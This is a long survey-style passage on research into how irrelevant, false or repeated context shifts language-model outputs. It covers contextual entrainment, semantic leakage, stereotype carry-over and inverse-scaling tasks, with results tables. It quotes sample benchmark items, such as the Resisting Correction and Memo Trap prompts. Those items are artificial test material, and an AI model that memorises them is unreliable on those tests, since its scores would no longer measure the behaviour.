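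The changes were statistically significant in all five models (p < 0.0001), but the p-values are probably too low because the same facts recur in many test prompts (the capital-city relation has only 24 countries), so the prompts are not independent. The consistency of the results is better evidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the distractor's average logit rose in all 16 relations listed, under all three kinds of context in the table.

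Still, the study tracked only the right answer and the words in the context. It did not control for the possibility that unlikely words in general became more likely, including ones that aren't in the prompt.

### Which context comes closest to changing the answer?

The irrelevant fact shifted the log-odds towards the distractor the most, by 6.15, compared with 5.18 for the random token and 3.33 for the related fact. Yet the related distractor ended up much closer to being chosen. After a related fact, the right answer's average logit was 4.45 higher than the distractor's, or odds of about 86 to 1 in favour of the right answer. After an irrelevant fact, it was 7.49 higher, or odds of about 1,800 to 1.

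Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, measured how this lead changes when the prompt includes a related fact worded like the query, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 19 types of relation. In 75.5% of 2,280 test prompts, the model favoured the right answer without the added fact, and adding the fact cut the right answer's lead over the distractor by at least 0.5. The average cut in these prompts was 3.86, which divides the odds in favour of the right answer by about 47. This average leaves out prompts where the fact had a weak effect, so it doesn't describe all prompts. Facts about attributes were less disruptive than the rest, and only 48.8% of prompts with them met both conditions.

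When irrelevant text lowers the probability of the right answer, little of that probability goes to the distractor. In Niu and colleagues' averages, an irrelevant fact lowered the right answer's probability by about 0.03, while the distractor's rose by 0.0024. A random word lowered the right answer's probability by about 0.05, while its own rose by 0.0032. In both cases, over nine-tenths of the lost probability went to other tokens. Other words in an irrelevant sentence could each have gained a little, but this can't explain the result for the random context, which is only one token long.

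The right answer's logit also falls, which copying the distractor wouldn't by itself explain. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the query "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful." in front of it lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, while "Calculator." lowered it by only 0.2. These numbers are for one query, but they match the direction of the averages above. The study also searches for the attention heads responsible, which are covered later.

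### Is this just the copying of repeated sequences?

Researchers already knew that language models continue repeated sequences. If a prompt contains the meaningless string "Category 40 ids node struction" and later repeats it up to "node", the model predicts "struction". In this pattern, called *induction*, a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. Contextual entrainment doesn't require the preceding text to be repeated. The word "Promotion" at the start of a prompt about mangoes becomes more likely even though the query repeats nothing that came before it.

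The two effects are harder to separate in the other contexts. "Bananas are white" and "They are" share the word "are", which could act as a cue for "white". Zheng and Shi's prompts repeat nearly the whole sentence. Kukreja and colleagues tested the cue's role by removing it from the earlier text but keeping the word that might be copied in the same position. Copying weakened but didn't disappear. Induction therefore probably explains part of the rise when the context resembles the query.

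### False facts and helpful ones

A false statement had a stronger effect than a true one. When the query asks which continent Greece is on, "Japan is in Africa" raises the logit of "Africa" by more than "Japan is in Asia" raises that of "Asia". Meaning therefore affects the size of the shift, although entrainment also occurs with random words. Niu and colleagues see this as a sign that models are especially vulnerable to misinformation. The experiment shows stronger copying from false sentences, but it doesn't test whether the model accepts them, since the false claim is about Japan and the query is about Greece.

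Unrequested facts can also help, as the sentence about Russian did in the Argentina example. For questions about a country's language, a related fact raised the average probability of the right language from 0.23 to 0.56. Even an irrelevant fact raised it by as much, while a random word lowered it from 0.22 to 0.18. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to depend on the context being about languages. A plain statement of fact may be enough to indicate that another should follow.

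Related facts helped almost as much with currencies, raising the probability of the right answer from 0.19 to 0.51. But they lowered the probability of the right continent for a landmark from 0.36 to 0.28, perhaps because there are so few continents that another landmark's continent is a likely wrong answer. Overall, related facts raised the right answer's logit in 10 of the 16 listed relations and lowered it in 6.

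### From single words to whole sentences

A model rarely answers with a single token. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how much more likely a whole sentence becomes when it has already appeared in the prompt. For a context sentence $c$ of $n$ tokens and a query $q$, their measure is the average rise in log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{E}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log P(c_i \mid c, q, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}) - \log P(c_i \mid q, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})\Big]$$

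The researchers feed the sentence to the model one token at a time, as if it were the answer, and record the probability of each next token. Averaging doesn't favor long or short spellings here, because both terms score the same sentence.

The study covers 26 open-weight models from seven families. Its factual questions come from LRE. For the question "Which country is Tokyo in?", a true context might be "Paris is part of France." and a false one "Tokyo is part of France." Its opinion questions come from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes. The context for these is an opinion on a different question, such as a remark about immigrant neighbours before a question about the importance of family.

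In six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, true factual sentences gained an average of 2.02 in log-probability per token when they appeared in the prompt, which made each token about 7.5 times as likely. At that rate, a six-token sentence becomes more than 180,000 times as likely. It can still be an improbable answer if it was very unlikely to begin with, as "Paris is part of France" would be in reply to a question about Tokyo.

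The measure doesn't separate entrainment from induction. When the researchers score the word "France", the model has already received "Paris is part of" twice, once in the context and once as the start of the answer being scored. Induction uses this kind of repeated cue. A high average could therefore come mostly from the later tokens, even if the model is unlikely to begin the sentence. The first token's score would better indicate what the model will write when it isn't given the start of the answer.

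### How accuracy changes, and what instruction tuning does

Liu and Chu also let the models answer freely and checked whether the answers contained the right one. The table gives the accuracy in per cent:

| Model | No added statement | True statement about another subject | False statement about the query's subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
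| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |

The largest drop was in the Llama base model, from 79.4% to 22.4% after a false statement. The base models lost an average of 25.5, 31.9 and 13.5 percentage points across these two kinds of context and a third, in which the prompt contains the model's own earlier answer. Their instruction-tuned versions lost an average of 15.3, 9.5 and 4.5 points.

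Instruction tuning helps most when the statement is true. Across the three families, the average loss falls from about 32 points in base models to 4 in tuned ones after a true statement, and from 38 to 17 after a false one. Part of the remaining loss may reflect a reasonable use of the prompt. Someone who writes that Tokyo is part of France and then asks which country Tokyo is in may be setting up a fictional world, where "France" would be the right answer.

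Instruction tuning hardly reduced entrainment. The average rise per token was 2.42 in the base model and 2.32 in the tuned one for Gemma, 2.11 and 2.14 for Llama, and 1.67 and 1.48 for Mistral. Niu and colleagues' data show a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the three kinds of context raised the distractor's logit by 4.01 to 4.92 in the base model and by 3.43 to 4.58 in the tuned one. The tuned models gave better answers even though the repeated text affected them about as strongly as before.

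One possible reason is that the right answer has a larger lead in tuned models, so the same shift overturns it less often. Another is that a base model may not treat the text as a question to answer. It might continue with another statement or question, which string matching would count as an error even if the model never named the wrong country. This could explain why the Gemma base model scored only 7.6% after a harmless true statement but did better after a false claim about the subject of the question. The accuracy figures don't show how many errors were copies of the distractor.

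Instruction tuning did not reliably help on opinion questions. Liu and Chu checked whether a model's answer stayed on the same side, for or against, after they added an opinion about something else to the prompt. They determined the side by comparing the answer's embedding, a numerical summary of its meaning, with the embeddings of a supporting and an opposing statement. Instruction tuning made Llama and Mistral more consistent and Gemma less consistent.

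Averaged over the six models, initially supportive answers stayed supportive in 82.1% of cases after a supportive statement and 73.4% after an opposing one. Initially opposed answers stayed opposed in 63.6% of cases after an opposing statement and 54.9% after a supportive one. The side of the added opinion made a difference of 8.7 points in both groups. The remaining inconsistency is harder to attribute. Opposed answers changed sides in about a fifth of cases even when the prompt repeated the model's own answer, which suggests that some of the variation comes from unstable answers or from the classification. The added opinions came from only five survey questions.

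### Opposite trends as models grow

Niu and colleagues tested no model with more than 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) examined how entrainment changes with parameter count. They tested seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters and checked the results on six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion. The models in each family share the same basic design, so differences between them are easier to attribute to size than differences between unrelated models.

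They fitted the rise in the distractor's logit to a power law:

$$E(N) = a \cdot N^b$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $a$ sets the overall level, and the exponent $b$ determines whether entrainment rises or falls with model size, and how fast. On log-log axes, the curve is a straight line with slope $b$. Each doubling of the model's size multiplies entrainment by $2^b$, so a negative exponent means larger models show less of it.

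The results for Cerebras-GPT were:

| Added context | Exponent $b$ (95% interval) | Rise in distractor's logit, 111M → 13B | Right answer's logit lead with context, 111M → 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | −0.330 (−0.44 to −0.22) | 9.69 → 2.30 | −5.53 → 1.03 |
| Related | −0.135 (−0.16 to −0.11) | 7.06 → 3.90 | −4.09 → 4.37 |
| Irrelevant | +0.091 (+0.05 to +0.13) | 3.02 → 4.61 | 3.33 → 5.96 |
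| Random | +0.217 (+0.14 to +0.30) | 0.82 → 1.97 | 5.54 → 8.24 |

According to the fitted exponents, doubling the number of parameters reduces entrainment by about 20% for false statements and increases it by about 16% for random tokens. The Pythia exponents have the same signs but are somewhat smaller in magnitude: −0.258 for counterfactual contexts, −0.089 for related ones, +0.078 for irrelevant ones and +0.156 for random tokens.

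Niu and colleagues' two Llama 2 models show the same split, which gives some support from a third family. From 7 to 13 billion parameters, the distractor's rise shrank from 4.10 to 3.63 after related facts, but grew from 3.05 to 3.84 after irrelevant facts and from 1.89 to 3.91 after random tokens. Two sizes are too few to estimate a trend.

Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at picking up and copying patterns in the prompt and at suppressing content that conflicts with what they learnt in training. A random word contains no claim that could conflict with the model's knowledge, so only the copying tendency would apply. This account fits the data, but the researchers measured only the models' outputs and didn't test whether two separate processes produce them.

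The study also concludes that larger models become relatively worse at ignoring arbitrary words. These words do shift the logits more in larger models, but that doesn't mean larger models are more likely to output them. In the smallest Cerebras-GPT model, the right answer's average logit was 6.27 higher than the random token's without the context and 5.54 higher with it. In the largest model, the lead fell from 10.42 to 8.24, which is a larger drop, but the right answer was still further ahead than in the smallest model. Irrelevant facts follow the same pattern. False statements shifted the logits less in larger models, and the final result improved too. The smallest model favoured the wrong answer by a wide margin, while the largest favoured the right one on average.

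Extending these trends to much larger models would be risky, because most of the change in Cerebras-GPT happened among the smaller models. Its entrainment by false statements had fallen to 2.46 at 2.7 billion parameters, then rose to 2.77 at 6.7 billion and ended at 2.30. Its entrainment by irrelevant facts levelled off at about the same size. Pythia's figures for false statements fell more steadily, from 2.93 at 2.8 billion parameters to 2.06 at 12 billion.

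### Two studies disagree about false statements

Liu and Chu tested how model size affects entrainment in 20 models from four families, up to Qwen2.5-72B. Like Kukreja and colleagues, they found that true statements entrained larger models less. They found the same for repeated opinions. In the Qwen3 family, the rise per token for a repeated opinion was 3.91 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

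This part of the study also comes close to providing the missing control for absent words. Opinion sentences that were neither in the prompt nor an answer to the question became more likely, by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 per token in the smallest models and 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. Liu and Chu think that larger models are better at picking up the topic and style of the context. (A later section covers *semantic leakage*, in which an unrelated concept in the prompt influences the output's meaning.) Subtracting the midpoints of these ranges from the Qwen3 figures leaves a rise of about 3.4 in the smallest model and 2.5 in the largest that depends on the sentence being in the prompt. This rough estimate suggests that most of the sentence-level effect is not a general preference for opinion-like text.

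For false factual statements the two studies disagree. Liu and Chu found that entrainment increased slightly with size, while Kukreja and colleagues found a fourfold decrease. Both used false claims about the subject of the query, but they embedded and scored them differently:

- In Kukreja and colleagues' test, the claim has the same wording as the query, as in "The capital of Germany is Munich. The capital of Germany is". The score is the change in the logit of the single next token, "Munich". The repeated opening is a strong cue for induction.
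- In Liu and Chu's test, the claim is a statement and the query is a question, as in "Tokyo is part of France. Which country is Tokyo in?" The score is the average change in log-probability over the whole false sentence. Most of its tokens, such as "Tokyo is part of", would be just as suitable in a true answer.

The smaller models in the first test may have copied "Munich" mainly because the wording matched, and the larger ones may have had enough knowledge of Germany not to copy it. Averaging over the whole sentence could hide this difference, which would appear at the one word that makes the sentence false. Another possible explanation is that larger models give "Tokyo is part of France" a lower probability without any context. Its log-probability can then rise more when context is added, so entrainment can increase even if the sentence ends up no more likely than in a small model. Neither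 explanation has direct support yet. Testing them would require running both kinds of prompt on the same models and reporting the probability of the false word separately.

The studies also used different model families and size ranges, so we can't attribute the disagreement to the prompts alone. Together, they suggest that true statements of the same kind as the answer entrain larger models less. For false statements, whether entrainment rises or falls with model size may depend on the wording and the measure. The evidence for an increase with random tokens comes mainly from two older families of base models, because Liu and Chu didn't test random tokens.

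Neither study included a frontier model. Liu and Chu also switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. It is still unknown how much a repeated word affects the strongest current models, and whether their reasoning corrects for it.

### Models that also read images

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, so irrelevant material can reach them as text or as another image. *ENTRAP-VL* (Goyal, Das and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,500 test items for studying entrainment through each channel. It also distinguishes two kinds of falsehood that a text-only test of world knowledge treats as one. If a photo shows a doormat that reads "welcome", the statement that it reads "departure" is false of this mat but could be true of another, while the statement that the mat makes people lighter is false of every mat. The paper doesn't report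 results for any model.

*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) added unrelated sentences from Wikipedia to image questions from four benchmarks. The sentences generally lowered performance and made negative answers more common. These effects were stronger when the prompt introduced the sentence as a caption that might be related to the image. The paper did not measure the probability of copied words.

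## Can the meaning of unrelated material steer the output?

Given the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". The model seems to have drawn on a learnt association between yellow and American school buses. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, named this *semantic leakage*. They define it as an undue influence of the meaning of prompt words on the output, which makes the output more closely related to those words than it would be in natural text. Contextual entrainment, which makes a word more likely because it has already appeared, can't explain the example because none of the words in "school bus driver" is in the prompt.

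In another example, the prompt said that a man likes koalas, and the model completed his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves. The literal meaning of an idiom can also affect the output when the prompt uses the idiom figuratively. When a prompt described a woman who got cold feet before speaking and stayed at home injured the next day, GPT-4 generated a hurt ankle as the injury.

Prompts in two languages help separate leakage from copying. Gonen and colleagues wrote the sentence with the concept in Hebrew or Chinese and the sentence to be completed in English, so GPT-4o could not copy the concept word directly into its English answer. Human judges still found leakage with these prompts, at about the same rate as with English-only prompts.

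### Detecting a leak

The log-odds shift between two spellings needs candidates chosen in advance. That is difficult here, since a fondness for koalas could surface as eucalyptus, Australia or a job at a zoo. Gonen and colleagues therefore compare whole outputs. A *test prompt* contains the concept ("He likes koalas. His favorite food is"), and a *control prompt* leaves it out ("His favorite food is"). If $c$ is the concept and $y_{\text{test}}$ and $y_{\text{control}}$ are the two outputs, each pair scores

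$$L = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{sim}(c, y_{\text{test}}) > \text{sim}(c, y_{\text{control}}) \\ 0.5 & \text{if they are equal} \\ 0 & \text{if } \text{sim}(c, y_{\text{test}}) < \text{sim}(c, y_{\text{control}}) \end{cases}$$

The *Leak-Rate* is the average over all pairs, as a percentage. A model that ignores the concept should score 50%. The researchers computed the similarities with three automatic measures. BERTScore matches two texts token by token, while SentenceBERT and an OpenAI model each turn each text into a single vector.

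The study tested three GPT models and ten Llama models on 109 prompts about colours, animals, food, songs, jobs and similar subjects, with ten outputs at each of four temperatures where possible. All 13 models scored above 50% on every measure. Scores ranged from 61.2% to 78.1% with BERTScore and SentenceBERT, and from 72.8% to 85.5% with OpenAI's embeddings.

Chance alone gives a Leak-Rate of 50%, so a rate of 77% does not mean that 77% of outputs leaked. If a share $p$ of the outputs leaks and the rest are counted as leaks half the time, the rate is $p + (1-p)/2$. GPT-4o's 76.9% on BERTScore would then correspond to leakage in about 54% of outputs. Leak-Rate also does not measure the size of the difference, so a faint resemblance counts as much as an obvious one.

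To check the automatic measures, two native English speakers who didn't know the study's purpose judged which of two outputs was more closely related to the concept. Their judgements gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct a rate of 66.7%, compared with 71.2% to 77.3% from the automatic measures. The two speakers agreed well with each other (rank correlation 0.68) but only moderately with BERTScore (0.39). The effect is therefore real, but the automatic measures probably overestimate it and are unreliable for single examples.

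The meaning of unrelated words in the prompt also affected longer outputs. When GPT-4o wrote about a child named Coral, it included a seaside town, a basket for seashells and dolphin companions. It also suggested blueberry pancakes to a user who wanted to cook with a blue pan.

The control prompts are usually a sentence shorter than the test prompts, so some of the difference could come from adding any sentence about an animal. An older design avoids this by swapping the concept instead of removing it. *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (2020) compares the probability of "pilot" in "I want to become a ___" after the word "airplane" and after the unrelated word "table". This brings back the paired comparison of probabilities but requires choosing the target word beforehand.

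Tone can carry over as well as topic. In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) put a cheerful, neutral or unhappy sentence before an unrelated phrase and used a sentiment classifier to score the continuation. After "She received an angry phone call", a small Llama model continued "The painting reveals" with a dark secret about her husband's past. On the hand-written prompts, the emotional tone moved towards that of the added sentence in 65% to 77% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. An instruction to ignore irrelevant information made no consistent difference.

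### Does leakage grow with model size?

Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, expected small models to leak less because they would have learnt fewer associations. She tested instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on the original 109 prompts and on 720 new ones about colours. She concluded that leakage tends to rise with size, though not strictly, since the 3-billion-parameter model often leaked more than the 7-billion one.

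Köprü and colleagues tested three of the same models on their own prompts and found nearly the reverse. The table shows Leak-Rates in per cent:

| Qwen2.5-Instruct model | Smilga, original prompts: BERTScore / SentenceBERT | Smilga, colour prompts: BERTScore / SentenceBERT | Köprü and colleagues, hand-written prompts: SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 69.3 / 77.5 | 60.7 / 61.2 | 87 |
| 1.5B | 75.2 / 79.4 | 71.8 / 69.6 | 78 |
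| 3B | 83.0 / 73.9 | 77.4 / 80.3 | 79 |
| 7B | 74.8 / 80.6 | 73.4 / 66.4 | not tested |

In Llama base models, Köprü and colleagues saw leakage fall from 83% at 1 billion parameters to 69% at 8 billion.

Copying accounts for some of the rise in Smilga's results. The 3-billion-parameter model often repeated the concept. For example, it put "tangerine orange" candles on a cake with tangerine orange icing. The metric also counts repetition that makes sense, such as mentioning the "green house" after a prompt in which the house was painted green. Prompts that name a colour but call for something else, such as a job, leave less room for repetition. The BERTScore rate on these prompts rose from 65.0% in the smallest model to 88.5% in the largest, while the SentenceBERT rate stayed at about 70%.

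The same discrepancy between measures appears in the original study's Llama 2 base models. As model size increased from 7 to 70 billion parameters, the rate rose from 66.8% to 71.9% with BERTScore but fell from 64.9% to 63.2% with SentenceBERT. These experiments don't establish a general trend with size.

The effect of instruction tuning is also unsettled. Gonen and colleagues found that the tuned version leaked more in each of their five Llama pairs, though the difference was not significant for Llama-2-13B. They suspect that tuning rewards specific, informative-looking answers, and that a themed answer looks more informative than a generic one. Köprü and colleagues found that leakage increased with tuning in some pairs and decreased in others.

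### Henry's koalas and Michael's dinner

Perhaps the model is making a reasonable guess about a character. A man who likes yellow might be slightly more likely to enjoy driving a yellow bus, and the prompt offers nothing else to go on. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this explanation by attaching the concept to somebody else. They put 246 concepts into three configurations, which makes 738 prompts:

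- "He likes koalas. His favorite food is"
- "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is"
- "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"

In the third configuration, the Leak-Rate stayed above 50% in all nine models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and the base and instruction-tuned versions of four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Four of the nine leaked more in these mismatched prompts than in the matched ones. If the models were inferring Michael's tastes from facts about Michael, Henry's koalas should have no effect and the rate should be about 50%. Leakage therefore doesn't require a guess about one person's character, although such a guess may still add to it in the matched prompts.

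The same researchers then asked whether a stereotype associated with a background detail can influence the model's output. They collected 124 concepts with a gender stereotype, such as a cosmetics store or a hardware store. In the *direct* condition, a person of unstated gender engages with the concept ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"). In the *indirect* condition, the concept is only nearby ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). The control for the indirect condition mentions only a street.

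When asked for the person's likely gender, the models answered "female" 14.2% of the time after the indirect control and 34.8% of the time after an indirect mention of a female-associated concept. Across all concepts, indirect mentions shifted answers towards the stereotype 73% as much as direct mentions did.

Chen and colleagues also measured the log-odds shift directly in four base models. They gave each model only the first sentence and compared the next-token probabilities of female words such as "She" with those of male words such as "He". The shift towards the stereotyped gender averaged 0.81 in the direct condition and 0.66 in the indirect one, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2 and 1.9. In the indirect condition, 119 of the 124 concepts moved the odds in the stereotyped direction. Female-associated concepts had a larger effect than male-associated ones. The choice of control may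 explain part of that difference, because neutral concepts such as a coffee shop also moved the odds slightly towards female words.

Some indirect sentences do give a clue to the person's gender. In one template, someone mentions a friend who works in the stereotyped occupation, and friends are often of the same gender. In another, someone sees an online advertisement for a store, and the advertiser may have targeted them. But this evidence is probably too weak to justify a shift four-fifths as large as the one for people who shop, work or train in such places.

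### The secret in the story

Leakage is more clearly an error when the prompt forbids it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story on any subject. They then showed a second copy of the model two stories written with different secrets and asked which one matched a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

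The secret word never appeared in a story, but when it was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The researchers also tried a stronger instruction to avoid any theme, image or word choice associated with the secret. The percentages below are correct choices between two stories, and the last column shows how often a guesser named the exact word within 20 attempts after the milder instruction.

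| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations | Exact word named, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 |

The stronger instruction pushed the stories away from the secret. Told to hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate at a wall and drives off at over ninety miles an hour. The guesser looked for a patient story and chose the other one. A score far below 50% still carries information, because someone who knows the stories avoid the secret can reverse the guess, turning 8.8% into 91.2%. Only DeepSeek's stories were close to neutral.

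Concealment did keep guessers from naming the exact word in most attempts. Across the seven models, they named it in 45 of 210 attempts after the milder instruction and in 2 of 210 after the stronger one. Reversing the guess also requires knowing what instruction the writer had. When guessers were told to look for conspicuous avoidance, their accuracy rose above 50% for only two of the six models tested this way, Opus (59.5%) and Grok (69.8%).

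The milder instruction also had some effect. When the prompt said only "Your word is" and the word, with no request for secrecy, four of the five main models scored 97% to 100%. Those scores don't clearly show leakage, because a writer given a word and asked for a story may reasonably take the word as the theme. Asking for secrecy lowered the score by 20 to 27 points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet and by 57 for GPT-5.4. Opus scored 78% with or without the request.

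Holtzman and West count the scores below 50% as leakage and conclude that all seven models leak. The evidence is weakest for GPT-5.4 under the milder instruction, where the score was 43.3% with Opus reading its stories and exactly 50% with DeepSeek reading them. The sample for each model is also effectively smaller than 420, because the 420 choices come from pairing the same 15 stories in every possible way. One unusual story affects dozens of choices, so the results look more statistically significant than they are. The main pattern also appears with other words, but more weakly. With 15 randomly sampled nouns, the first four models in the table scored 60% to 70%.

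Leakage depended on how many choices the task left open. One-line jokes showed none, largely because the models reused stock jokes. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of its 15 secrets. In essays, only Llama leaked clearly, choosing live music as its topic when the secret was "violin". Model size had a more consistent effect here than in the sentence-completion tests. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage and a 70-billion one scored 84%, while Gemma 3 rose from 59% at 4 billion to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. A small model that makes little use of the system message over a long story leaks less of it.

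A more sensitive measure shows a small effect even in a model with 8 billion parameters. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B not to mention a concept, such as a white bear, while describing a related scene, such as an arctic environment. The model never mentioned the concept, but its text was slightly closer in meaning to it than text written without the instruction, by 0.012 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. A simple classifier could also detect the concept in the model's internal state, though the signal was weaker than when the prompt asked for the concept. The researchers didn't test whether this internal signal causes the change in the text.

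### When is a themed answer a departure?

A story about Coral is no worse for being set by the sea. Smilga argues that leakage can keep a text coherent and make it richer. Without leakage, her smallest model put the same tree in the yard whether the house was black, green, brown or orange. Gonen and colleagues likewise say that leakage is not necessarily good or bad.

Readers also expect details to matter. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) summarises two standard accounts of this expectation, Grice's maxim that speakers should be relevant and Sperber and Wilson's principle that an utterance implies it is worth the effort of processing. A person who reads "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is" may well wonder why Henry came up and complete the sentence with a joke about eucalyptus. The mismatched-person test rules out an inference about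 Michael, but not one about what the prompt's writer intended.

Having people complete the same prompts would help settle how much of the influence is "undue". Gonen and colleagues define leakage relative to natural text but measure it relative to the model's control outputs, and their human judges only compared outputs. If people's completions also had a Leak-Rate of 65%, much of what the metric detects would be ordinary writing.

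A leak therefore departs from the intended task if the prompt's writer would not want the concept to change the answer. This is often obvious in image generation, where an ambiguous word has one intended meaning and the picture shows another. *Follow the Flow* (2025) counts a leak only if replacing the distracting cue with a neutral one restores the intended meaning. By this standard, two open image models leaked in 79% and 94% of the test prompts, and a closed one in 26%. The injured ankle is also an error if the writer wanted the idiom understood. Guessing a gender from a shop across the street is a mistake in any task that calls for a judgement about the person, and a story that hints at a secret violates an explicit instruction.

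This question arises in everyday use when assistants remember their users. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) sorts memories by their relevance to a request. For example, a taste for Sichuan food is irrelevant to a question about the weather but may help with a food order, while vegetarianism should always affect the order. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) asks general questions and checks whether the assistant forces unrelated preferences into its answers. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that models with access to user memories often overused them and attended substantially more to the memories than to the user's question, even after adjusting for length.

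## When does familiar or repeated text win over the instruction?

Suppose a user asks a model to repeat a sentence exactly, and the sentence contains the misspelling "prios". Similar sentences in the training data almost always have "priors". The correct spelling is a *strong prior*, which is a continuation so familiar from training, or so strongly suggested by nearby text, that it competes with the instruction. An instruction to copy a sentence has only one right answer, so any change is an error, whereas semantic leakage is often hard to call an error because the prompt leaves the answer open.

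### Fonder or heavy?

The competing continuation can come from training or from the prompt. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe tasks that set the two against each other. They ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Of the 99 entries, 11 won prizes.

In *Redefine*, one of the winning tasks, prompts redefine π as 462 and ask for its first digit. The wrong answer, 3, appears nowhere in the prompt, so models' tendency to give it comes from training. *Pattern Match Suppression* asks for a sequence that alternates between two symbols but ends unexpectedly, then supplies "A, B, A, B, A,". Here the pattern in the prompt favours the wrong answer, B. Models learn to continue patterns in training, but the symbols in the prompt determine which answer that habit favours.

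*Memo Trap* involves both the prompt and what the model learnt in training. Its prompt instructs the model to write a quotation that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The familiar ending, "fonder", isn't in the prompt. The model learnt it in training, but would be unlikely to predict it without those five opening words. A paired test could measure their effect by keeping the instruction and changing the opening to something unfamiliar, such as "Absence makes the suitcase grow".

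A recognisable format may also act as a trigger. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) framed trivial counting questions as famous paradoxes. OpenAI's o3 answered more accurately when the researchers inserted more distracting puzzles. They suggest that the familiar framing led o3 to treat the question as hard, and that the extra puzzles made the paradox less recognisable.

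### Copying a mistake on purpose

The contest's version of the "prios" problem is *Resisting Correction*, with 7,344 items. Each prompt starts with an instruction to repeat the input and a few examples of sentences with their copies. Then comes an altered sentence, which may contain a typo, a plural in place of a singular, or a changed word in a famous quotation. The prompt also includes the start of the copy and stops just before the altered word:

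- Input: "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions."
- Copy so far: "We suspect that larger language models will follow"
- Candidates: "prios" (right) and "priors" (wrong)

As in the spelling tests on T5, the score is the right candidate's share of the two candidates' combined probability. If the model gives 0.06 to "prios", the right candidate, and 0.02 to "priors", the score is 0.75. A score above 0.5 counts as correct, and random guessing gets half the items right. The score ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so a model can pass an item and still write a third word when it generates freely.

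Contextual entrainment should help here, because "prios" is already in the prompt. The instruction and the examples also favour "prios", and only the model's training favours "priors". Small models usually chose the misspelled word, while larger ones more often chose the correction. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models have stronger expectations about which sentences are grammatical. Crowd workers agreed with the intended answer on every item in a sample of at least 50.

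Further training to make models helpful didn't fix the problem, even though it should make them better at following instructions. Performance fell more steeply with size in two series of models trained this way, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The contest did not put its prompts into the dialogue format that Anthropic's tuned models expected, which may have affected their results. On Memo Trap, GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

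### A decline that partly reversed

Soon after the contest, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran its tasks on PaLM, a family of Google base models with up to 540 billion parameters. They used the contest's own prompts and then added one solved item to each. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Task | Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
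| Resisting Correction | Original | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Resisting Correction | With a solved item | 95.2 | 90.9 | 96.6 | 98.4 |
| Memo Trap | Original | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Memo Trap | With a solved item | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| Redefine | Original | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Redefine | With a solved item | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Original | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
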